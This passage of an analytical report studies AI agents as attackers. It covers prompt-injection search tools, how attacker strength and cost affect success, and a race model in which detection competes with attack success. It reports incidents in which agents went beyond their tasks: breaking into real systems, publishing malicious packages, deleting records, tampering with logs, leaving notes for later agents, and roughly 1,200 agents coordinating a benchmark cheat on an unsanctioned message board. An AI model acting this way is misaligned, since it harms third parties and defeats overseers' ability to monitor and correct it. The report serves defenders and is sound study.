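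Classifiers for malware and exploits can also miss a fake note from the shop's owner, because it contains neither. Wang and colleagues ran PIMiner on Claude models through a Claude Code subscription, and small models from OpenAI and Google also served as attackers using its strategy library. These were benchmark tests with no real victims, but they show that commercial models can write working injections.

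A model provider could look for a customer who requests dozens of variations on the same deceptive message, each after reporting that the last one failed. Legitimate red teams produce the same pattern, so the provider would also need to know who the customer is. Neither check is possible when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

### How much the attacker's strength matters

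A willing model also has to be capable. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which makes sense for attacks that rely mostly on persuasion.

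In the same experiments, each attacker also judged its own attempts to give itself feedback. Replacing that judge did not change the success rate when the attacker had many tries. But a separate program checked every reply afterwards and counted any success. On a live system, an attacker with a poor judge might break the target and not realise it.

An agent that keeps the same model succeeds less often over time, because its targets' owners install better ones. Suppose the attacker and the target both score 62% on MMLU-Pro. If the owner switches to a model that scores 80%, the success rate on Panfilov and colleagues' median curve falls from about 31% to about 9%. To keep up, the attacker would have to replace its own model from time to time. With open-weight models, that could be as simple as downloading a new file, although the new model might refuse to carry out attacks.

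General ability matters less in an attacker trained specifically for the job. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. The small Qwen3-4B attacker that broke members of the GPT-5.6 family is a similar exception. An owner therefore can't assume that a target is safe just because it is smarter than any model the attacker could afford.

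Winning one exchange is also much easier than completing a long operation. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out a simulated break-in at a company, moving from one computer to the next. The targets were ordinary computers rather than AI systems. The two scenarios had nine and ten tasks. The agents either worked on their own, planned the whole job first, or followed a plan written by an expert.

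The expert's plan gave the highest completion rates, but failures were frequent in all three conditions. The agents issued commands that didn't work, mishandled passwords and lost track of what they had already done. Mamun and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

Part of the difficulty is that the risk of failure adds up over many tasks. If an agent completes each of nine tasks 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the operation, it finishes only about 39% of the time. Agents that notice their mistakes and try again do better, and in the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude models kept going for between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

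### Memory that outlasts one run

A language model retains nothing from an earlier conversation unless its harness saves the information and supplies it again. Saved strategies and notes added almost 20 percentage points to PIMiner's success rate, and saving them takes only ordinary software. PIMiner's router, attacker and reviewer run as separate Claude Code sessions that share no memory, so a Python program writes each one's output to disk and puts the relevant parts into the next prompt.

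Keeping the files accurate is harder. Mamun and colleagues had a second model confirm each result before the planner recorded it, but agents still made repeated errors about the state of the operation. An attacker that records a failed attack as a success will repeat the mistake against every later target.

Agents have also built up a shared memory that nobody designed for them. In AISI's July test, an agent left instructions for later ones (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The same thing happened on a much larger scale at OpenAI that month, when about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Within four hours they had worked out a cheat that applied throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking.

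A group like this doesn't need any single agent to remember much. If one agent's run ends, another can continue from its notes. To stop the group from learning, an investigator would have to find and remove the notes as well as end the runs. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

### What a success costs

PIMiner's published costs give a rough estimate of the price of an attack. Of the $147 spent on its library, about $115 paid for the model that wrote the attacks. That model read about 78 million tokens, or pieces of words, because it had to reread its notes and earlier attempts at every step. Queries to the target were a small part of the total, and in an attack on a live system the target's owner would usually pay for them.

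The library needed at most 1,600 tries, so each try cost at least 9 cents. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At 9 cents a try, that is about $2.30 if *p* is 4%, and about $18 if *p* is 0.5%, the rate at which individual human attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Both are less than the $29 a thief would save by getting the $30 mug for $1.

These figures are illustrative, because real attacks vary in length and an attacker could use a cheaper model. Still, they show why cost is a weak defence. A target that is eight times harder to break costs about eight times as much to attack, but $18 or even $1,800 will not deter an attacker who stands to gain a company's customer database.

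Training an attacker model costs more. Wang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 queries to a target such as GPT-5 would cost over $100, before any spending on the attacker. GPT-Red is at the high end, having used as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a production model.

Panfilov and colleagues also review research showing that targets resist attacks better when they use more computing power for reasoning, and that attackers succeed more often when they use more to generate attacks. One group of researchers concluded that attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders gained from using it for adversarial training. If that holds for current agents, an owner can't protect a system just by matching the attacker's computing power.

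An agent operating without a person would also need a way to pay for its model. The Toronto worm avoided this expense by running its model on the computers it took over. Hackerbot-claw asked for donations. A stolen key would let an attacker use an AI service at someone else's expense. None of these agents is known to have earned enough to pay for its own model.

Small payments can be more awkward for an agent than large ones. During one of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. That failed, and the lack of money slowed the agent until it found a free email service and carried on.

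### The race between success and detection

If the attacker can afford to keep trying, the outcome depends on whether it succeeds before somebody detects it. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the owner detects it with probability *q*, independently of whether it succeeds. The race continues only if neither happens, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Let *P* be the chance that success comes no later than detection. Either the first try succeeds, or neither event happens and the race starts again:

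*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*P*.

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

The value *p* = 4% is illustrative but close to the rate OpenAI reports for new attacks by GPT-Red on GPT-5.6. The values of *q* are purely illustrative, because published tests of attackers don't measure how often an owner would have noticed. In the third column, the owner allows only ten tries. In the last column, the attacker has rehearsed on a copy until each live try has an even chance of working.

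| Chance of detection on each try | *p* = 4%, no limit on tries | *p* = 4%, at most ten tries | *p* = 50%, no limit on tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| 1% | 81% | 32% | 99% |
| 4% | 51% | 28% | 96% |
| 20% | 17% | 16% | 83% |

An owner who raises the detection rate from 1% to 20% cuts the attacker's chance of success from about 81% to 17%, even though the target is just as easy to fool. Better monitoring can therefore protect a system as much as a more resistant model can. A limit on tries helps most when monitoring is poor. At a 1% detection rate, a limit of ten tries cuts the attacker's chance from 81% to 32%. At 20%, the limit makes almost no difference, because the owner usually catches the attacker within ten tries.

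The last column shows that alarms alone give owners little protection against an attacker that has practised elsewhere. Such an attacker usually succeeds on its first or second live try, so a monitor has few chances to detect it. A monitor is more useful if it can block an action rather than just report it. The formula counts an attack that succeeds and sets off the alarm on the same try as a win for the attacker. If detection also blocks the action, the rehearsed attacker's chance of success at *q* = 20% falls from 83% to 67%.

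The race also assumes that detection ends the attack, but an attacker who loses one account can often open another. With four accounts, the 17% chance of success rises to about 53%, unless the owner recognises that they belong to the same attacker. On average, the attacker loses *q*(1 − *p*)/*p* accounts per success. That is about one account for every four successes at a detection rate of 1%, and nearly five accounts per success at 20%. Requiring a phone number or a payment for each new account makes those losses expensive.

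In practice, neither probability stays fixed. If the attacker learns from its failures, *p* rises. A monitor may also spot clumsy failures more easily than a polished message that works, so the tries it catches may be the ones that would have failed anyway.

The shop owner can therefore count refused price changes across all customers rather than separately for each chat, stop a conversation after a few refusals, and hold any unusually large price cut until she approves it.

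### Agents that attacked live systems without instructions

Real incidents have gone unnoticed for days or months. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. The security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th and ended all the runs within about an hour. Anthropic took until August to find one of its cases, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases suggest that the detection rate per action was low, at least before the companies and AISI knew what to look for.

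In AISI's test, two of the seven models took all 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). A single Mythos 5 agent took many of the 19 in one long series, which included the failed attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

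How much independence this shows is open to dispute. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior" and thinks the models found loopholes in their prompt rather than broke its rules. AISI's account partly supports him. Nobody had told the agents to leave other people's systems alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Whether the agents found loopholes or broke rules makes little practical difference to an outsider whose system they attack.

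The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved far more agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in the full report behind Greenblatt's summary. They report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, coordinating the hack over several days through their message board. The agents were trying to get the test's scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which is short for an incident this large.

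Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with a single Claude agent and each starting as an exercise against fictional targets. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems leaked a password or key, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, the model usually continued the attack.

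Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That doesn't show how often such serious cases occur among agents with internet access, because the search covered many kinds of work and many of the agents would have had no outside system to attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

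These incidents weaken the argument that a person must pick every target. But all of the agents had started with a hacking test, and Anthropic's and AISI's ran without the cyber safeguards on released models. Most of the victims were people or ordinary computer systems, and AISI reports no case of a coding assistant following the instructions Mythos 5 had planted.

### Who made each decision

The table compares the eight main cases by the five decisions in an attack. "Person" includes choices that researchers built into a test, and "not made" means the case never reached that decision or didn't need it. Some rows cover several experiments and describe the most typical one. For hackerbot-claw, the table covers only the attempts on Claude agents. For self-spreading instructions, the split in the first column comes from Microsoft Research's test, in which agents picked every victim after the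 first. Nobody chooses the victim of a trap for attack agents, because the victim comes to the trap.

The AI searched for a working attack in most of the cases, but people usually arranged the access. Only the agents that sabotaged each other came up with a hostile goal of their own.

| Case | Choosing the target | Setting the goal | Getting access | Searching for an attack | Acting on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
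| Viral chatbot conversations | Person | Person | Person | Not made | Not made |
| Reasoning models as jailbreakers | Person | Person | Person | AI | Not made |
| GPT-Red and the vending machine | Person | Person | Person | AI | AI |
| Public attack tools | Person | Person | Person | AI | Person |
| Hackerbot-claw | Unknown | Probably a person | Probably AI | Probably AI | Not made, as the agents refused |
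| Claude agents that sabotaged each other | AI, from two rivals | AI | Person | AI | AI |
| Self-spreading instructions | Person, then AI | Person | Person | AI | AI, by passing them on |
| Attack agents attacked in turn | Not made | Person | AI, by connecting to the trap | Person | Person |
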